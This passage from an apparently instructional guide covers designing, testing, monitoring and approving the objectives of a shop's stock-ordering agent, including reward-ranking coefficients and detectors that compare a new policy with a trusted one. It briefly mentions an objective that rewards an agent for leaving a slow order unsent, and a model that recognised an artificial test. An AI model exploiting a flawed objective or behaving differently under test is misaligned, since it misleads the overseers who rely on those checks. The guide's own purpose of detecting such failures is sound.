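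which gives q = 5/6. An agent with this reward would rather drive than stay parked as long as it crashed on fewer than one trip in six. To accept at most one crash in a million trips, the reward would have to score a crash at about −10 million.

Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points of the nine rewards into kilometres driven per collision. All nine allowed more collisions per kilometre than the researchers estimated for drunk 16–17-year-olds, and even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many. The estimate is rough, since it multiplies teenagers' ordinary collision rate by 37 to allow for alcohol, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The gap is too large for either point to change the conclusion.

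One defence of such lenient rewards is that an untrained agent facing a huge crash penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a competent policy, or start training with a low crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

The same question applies to the shop. Suppose a haulier charges $50 less per delivery but sometimes arrives a week late, leaving 100 customers waiting for that week. At p = $9, the agent will use this haulier as long as fewer than one delivery in 18 is late. An owner who finds that too many should raise the penalty.

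*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method for generating such questions automatically. A person chooses between two made-up outcomes, and the method rules out every set of weights that disagrees with the choice. With two measures, each answer halves the range of possible weights. If the owner knows only that the penalty lies between $1 and $65, six answers narrow it to a range of $1.

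The method skips questions that earlier answers have settled. This saves time, but because the answers can't contradict each other, one careless answer can exclude the right weights without anyone noticing. A reviewer should therefore repeat a few questions with different amounts.

### Changing one weight at a time

The next check is to raise and lower each weight in turn, recalculate the best plan each time, and plot the results for each goal separately. The total score can hide a large change in the result for one goal, as happens when the shop's objective includes a third goal.

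Suppose the staff dislike unloading lorries, so the owner adds a charge for each delivery and lets the agent order either every week or every second week. The holding cost is still $1 and the shortage penalty $9.

| Charge per delivery | Best plan | Average units left over | Average units short per week | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Every week | 40 | 1.4 | $153 |
| $110 | Every week | 40 | 1.4 | $163 |
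| $120 | Every second week | 88 | 2.4 | $169 |
| $130 | Every second week | 88 | 2.4 | $174 |

The total rises smoothly, but at a charge of about $113 the leftover stock more than doubles and the shortage rises by two thirds. Someone who watched only the total would miss this. The new plan also brings stock up to 236 units every second Monday, although the stockroom holds only 150. The average of 88 is within that limit, so the reviewer should plot the peak as well as the average.

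A jump can be legitimate, because the planner must choose either one delivery or two. It matters most when the chosen weight is close to the point where the plan changes. If the owner estimates the delivery charge at $110, give or take $20, and the jump falls within that range, the plan depends on which value the owner picks. The owner should then compare the two plans directly instead of trying to refine the estimate.

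An optimiser can recalculate the shop's plan in a moment, but a trained policy has to be retrained for each weight. Testing small versions saves money, but Pan and colleagues' experiments with larger agents, described earlier, are a good reason to repeat at least the most important tests at full size.

### Peaks, delays and price changes

An agent's good behaviour in ordinary weeks is weak evidence that it will behave well in unusual ones. Barati and Hu tested methods for ordering stock in 22 scenarios, which combined two supply networks with steady, seasonal and suddenly changing demand. The scenarios also varied in whether customers waited or left during a shortage, and whether their goodwill fell afterwards. One policy, trained to imitate an expert, earned 95% of the profit possible with perfect foresight when demand was steady, but 33% when demand shifted.

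Profit alone can also mislead in such tests. When Barati and Hu moved a trained policy to four networks that were not in its training, it still made a profit, earning between 41% and 84% as much as a conventional ordering rule. But it did not reliably send goods to the new shops. The simulator reports each cost separately, along with the fill rate and service level, so a reviewer can see this kind of failure.

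The goodwill scenarios also show that a short test can miss a small, steady harm. In this simulator, demand falls much faster after a shortage than it recovers. Barati and Hu calculate that demand tends to shrink unless at least 91.4% of periods pass without a shortage. For the weekly shop, the figure is 90%. If its customers behaved the same way, demand would typically fall by about 8% a year. Over a 13-week trial it would fall by only 2%, and ordinary variation would hide the drop. A penalty of about $10.60 would be enough to stop the decline. The simulator's rates are assumptions, so the owner would need real customer data before changing the penalty for this reason.

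Barati and Hu's scenarios do not include random delays or price changes, so a reviewer has to add them. The reviewer can test delays by having deliveries arrive after three weeks instead of at once, which will expose an agent that loses track of goods already on order.

Price changes test whether the objective includes purchase costs and weighs them sensibly. Suppose the supplier announces that the price will rise by $3 next Monday. Buying a unit of next week's stock now saves $3 and adds $1 in holding costs, so a shop with enough space should buy early. An agent whose objective omits purchase costs will order as usual.

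Now suppose the supplier announces that the price will fall by $10. An agent that counts purchase costs will order nothing this week, because making a customer wait incurs a $9 penalty but saves $10. About 60 customers will go without. The agent has followed its objective, so if the owner is unhappy with the result, the penalty is too low or the shop needs a limit on shortages.

Another of Knox and colleagues' checks can show whether the objective encourages odd behaviour seen in simulation. The reviewer copies the record of the run, removes the odd behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and scores both versions. Suppose a warehouse agent is scored on average delivery time. It completes nine orders in two days each and never sends the tenth, which would take 12 days. The average is two days in the original record and three in the edited one, where the agent sends the tenth order.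 Because a lower average scores better, the objective rewards leaving the order unsent, and more training would not fix the problem.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Checking pairs one at a time shows whether an objective is wrong but not how wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns the comparison into one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of plans or recorded runs, and the objective ranks the same set by score. If neither ranking contains ties, the coefficient is

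(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

It is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 for an objective that scores plans at random. With ties, the formula becomes

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)],

where P and Q count the pairs ranked the same way and the opposite way, X counts pairs tied only under the objective, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking.

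Suppose the shop's owner compares four stock targets and ranks them 138, 125, 170, 100, from best to worst. Four targets make six pairs:

| Penalty in the objective | Its ranking of the targets | Pairs that match the owner's | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100, 125, 138, 170 | 2 of 6 | −0.33 |
| $9 | 138, 125, 170, 100 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| $12 | 138, 125, 170, 100 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| $19 | 138, 170, 125, 100 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 |

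The coefficient easily rules out the $1 penalty. But every penalty from about $6 to $12 gets a perfect score, because the four plans differ too much to distinguish between those penalties. Adding plans that are more alike would help, if the owner can tell the plans apart.

Rescaling all the rewards by the same factor leaves the coefficient unchanged. Adding a potential-based bonus also leaves it unchanged if all the plans start in the same way, so the reviewer should compare plans that begin with the same stock.

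### Two studies with practitioners

In the 2025 study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty grid world that Booth and colleagues had used. They could see an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs. They picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. They found the task easier with the coefficient, rating the workload at about 1.9 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.2.

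The expert's ranking came from the game's real measure of success, so it contained no human error. The researchers also chose some reward functions that ranked situations by immediate reward alone, a fault people often overlook. Both choices probably made the coefficient look more useful than it would be in an ordinary firm.

In a harder task, described in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft between two flags. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change of weights. The other five saw only the scores their weights gave to the two runs in each pair.

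Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. This difference only just reached statistical significance. The published average and standard error for the second group imply that one of its five members succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never, so one more successful member would have doubled the group's average. The group with the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, but its members changed the weights almost as often, 44 times on average against 50.

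Agents trained on the game's standard reward landed on the pad every time, so the coefficient left plenty of room for improvement. Muslimani and colleagues also let a program choose the weights, using a smooth version of the coefficient that it could maximise directly. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual way of learning from preferences, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

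### How far to trust the rankings

The coefficient is only as reliable as the human rankings behind it. If the shop's planner underestimates how much customers mind waiting, an objective with the same error will score 1. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised limit, random errors do not change the best weights under their smooth version of the coefficient, provided that each answer is more likely right than wrong and some set of weights fits all the true preferences. The proof does not cover errors that the planner makes consistently.

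Even well-informed judges disagree. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, asked ten people who knew the racing game to choose the better of two simulated drivers. The judges agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. An objective that agreed with a judge that often would therefore score only about 0.57. A reviewer should have two people rank some of the same plans before deciding what counts as a low score.

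The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. In the grid world, the coefficients from 12 ranked runs closely tracked those from 1,200. Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons before it was clearly better than guessing at predicting which reward would train the preferred driver. A full ranking of 12 runs contains 66 pairs, so the gap between these studies is smaller than it looks. Ma and colleagues' comparisons also came from an AI model, which agreed with the human judges 74% of the time.

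An objective can also have a high coefficient and still rank a disastrous plan first. Suppose an objective ranks 20 plans correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 171 of the 190 pairs correctly and scores 0.80, but an agent choosing among these plans will pick the worst. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient because it covers the whole ranking and avoids the computation needed to train a policy. This is a sensible way to compare many draft objectives, but before one is used, the reviewer should also check the plan it ranks first.

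### Monitoring an agent in use

Once the agent is placing real orders, the shop should record each term of the objective separately. At a target of 138, the expected weekly cost of $52.65 consists of about $40 for holding stock and $13 for shortages. If holding costs fell by $10 and shortage costs rose by $10, the total would stay the same while the average number of customers waiting rose from 1.4 to 2.5.

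Problems are slow to detect from one product's records. At a 90% cycle service level, there is about a 3% chance of shortages in four or more of 13 weeks through bad luck alone, so four is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But even if the chance of a shortage rose to 25% a week, this alarm would go off in only about 42% of quarters. A company with many products can pool their records and detect a problem much sooner.

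Some useful measures should stay out of the objective. The shop could track how many customers return within a month, or count the stock by hand to check the agent's records. The agent has no direct incentive to improve these figures, so they can reveal harm that its score doesn't capture. The release trial for GPT-4o, described earlier, lacked this independence. An outside measure also becomes less independent if staff keep adjusting the weights until that measure looks good.

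Another check is to work backwards from the agent's stock targets, as in inverse optimisation, to find the penalty it is acting on, which may differ from the one in its instructions. Staff corrections should be checked the same way. If the planner regularly raises the agent's target, the planner is acting on a higher penalty, and the owner should find out why.

A company should rerun all its tests whenever it changes the model, because an upgrade can change behaviour, as it did between Claude Opus 5 and its successor in Vending-Bench. To make comparison easy, the company can give the old and new models the same records from a fixed set of past weeks, and a reviewer can compare their orders, implied penalties and messages. A model may recognise an artificial test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did, so the company should also have the new model propose orders on live data for a few weeks while the old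 model continues to place the actual orders.

### Comparison with a trusted policy

When nobody can measure the true objective directly, a company can still check whether a new agent behaves differently from one it trusts. Pan and colleagues tested this with policies from their traffic and epidemic simulators. For each task, they chose a small or medium-sized policy with acceptable results as the trusted one. At regular points in a new policy's run, a detector compared how likely the two policies were to take each possible action. It combined the differences into one score, where a higher score meant more suspicious behaviour.

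The researchers measured the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and one that guesses has 50%. The first task in the table had seven faulty policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs of one faulty and one acceptable policy. One detector ranked 17 of these pairs correctly, so its AUROC was 81%.

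| Task and fault in the proxy | Faulty policies | Acceptable policies | AUROC, average difference | AUROC, range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weight | 7 | 3 | 81% | 76% |
| Narrowing road, wrong weight | 9 | 3 | 89% | 74% |
| Highway merge, wrong scope | 9 | 7 | 75% | 57% |
| Highway merge, wrong concept | 7 | 16 | 53% | 71% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 6 | 7 | 45% | 88% |

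The detector that averaged the differences over a run did well on both misweightings but slightly worse than guessing on the epidemic. The detector that used the range of the differences did well on the epidemic, perhaps because the faulty policies differed sharply from the trusted one at only a few moments, such as when they imposed restrictions early. Someone who doesn't know the fault in advance can't tell which detector to rely on.

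These figures are also imprecise, because with 21 pairs, ranking one more correctly adds nearly five percentage points. The researchers left out policies that they could not clearly label as acceptable or problematic, which probably made the task easier. AUROC also does not show where to set the alarm threshold or how often false alarms will occur.

The method has a more basic weakness, which is that a policy may differ from the trusted one because it is better. If the trusted policy orders too much stock, a good replacement will look suspicious. For the shop, a large difference is best used as a reason for a person to look. The company could flag any order more than 20 units away from what the 138-unit rule would have placed, for the planner to review.

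### Approving a change of weights

Any change to the weights in a trade-off should be approved by someone responsible for both sides of it. In a small firm this is the owner, and in a larger one it is whoever is responsible for both costs and service. A warehouse manager judged only on stock levels has a reason to lower the shortage penalty, and a sales manager has a reason to raise it, so both should give evidence but neither should decide. Someone who did not write the objective should rerun the tests.

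The same approval should cover limits, the horizon, the discount factor, the terminal value and any wording that gives a language model its goals, because changing any of these can alter the trade-off even if the weights stay the same. Engineers can change a reward used only to help training without this approval, as long as they still judge the finished agent on the approved objective.

The European Commission's *Annex 4*, which lists the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, is a useful model for the written record. The documentation must cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, the goal the system optimises, and how much each of its parameters matters. It must also cover trade-offs, but only those made to meet the Act's own requirements. A shop's ordering agent would not normally count as high-risk, but its owner would still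 benefit from writing these things down.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the previous version in April, is aimed mainly at US banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it excludes generative and agentic AI models but covers other AI models. The guidance could therefore cover a bank's conventional optimiser but not a language-model agent with the same objective. The agent needs at least as much checking, so the bank should apply its own approval process to both.

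A record for the weekly shop can fit on one page. Suppose the owner raises the voucher for waiting customers from $7 to $10:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Shortage penalty from $9 to $12 per unit per week; holding cost stays at $1 |
| Reason | Voucher rises by $3; handling a late order still costs $2 |
| Meaning | Hold up to 12 extra units for a week to spare one customer a week's wait |
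| Expected effect | Stock target from 138 to 143; average leftover stock from 40 to 44; average shortage from 1.4 to 1.0 |
| Unchanged settings | 13-week horizon, weekly steps, no discounting, at least 38 units at the end, 150-unit stockroom |
| Versions | Model, instruction, forecasting program and solver |
| Tests | Pairs of plans, indifference points, weight changes and simulations, with results and any failures |
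| Approval | Names of the owner and the person who reran the tests, with the date |
| Review | After 13 weeks, or sooner if the shortage alarm goes off; restore $9 if the new penalty causes harm |

The settings that did not change belong in the record because nobody can reproduce the agent's behaviour from the weights alone. Of the ten self-driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that ended a drive. The expected effects belong there too, so that the owner can compare them with the results. If the owner writes down an expected leftover stock of 44 units before the change and the shop ends up with 60, something other than the new penalty probably affected the result.
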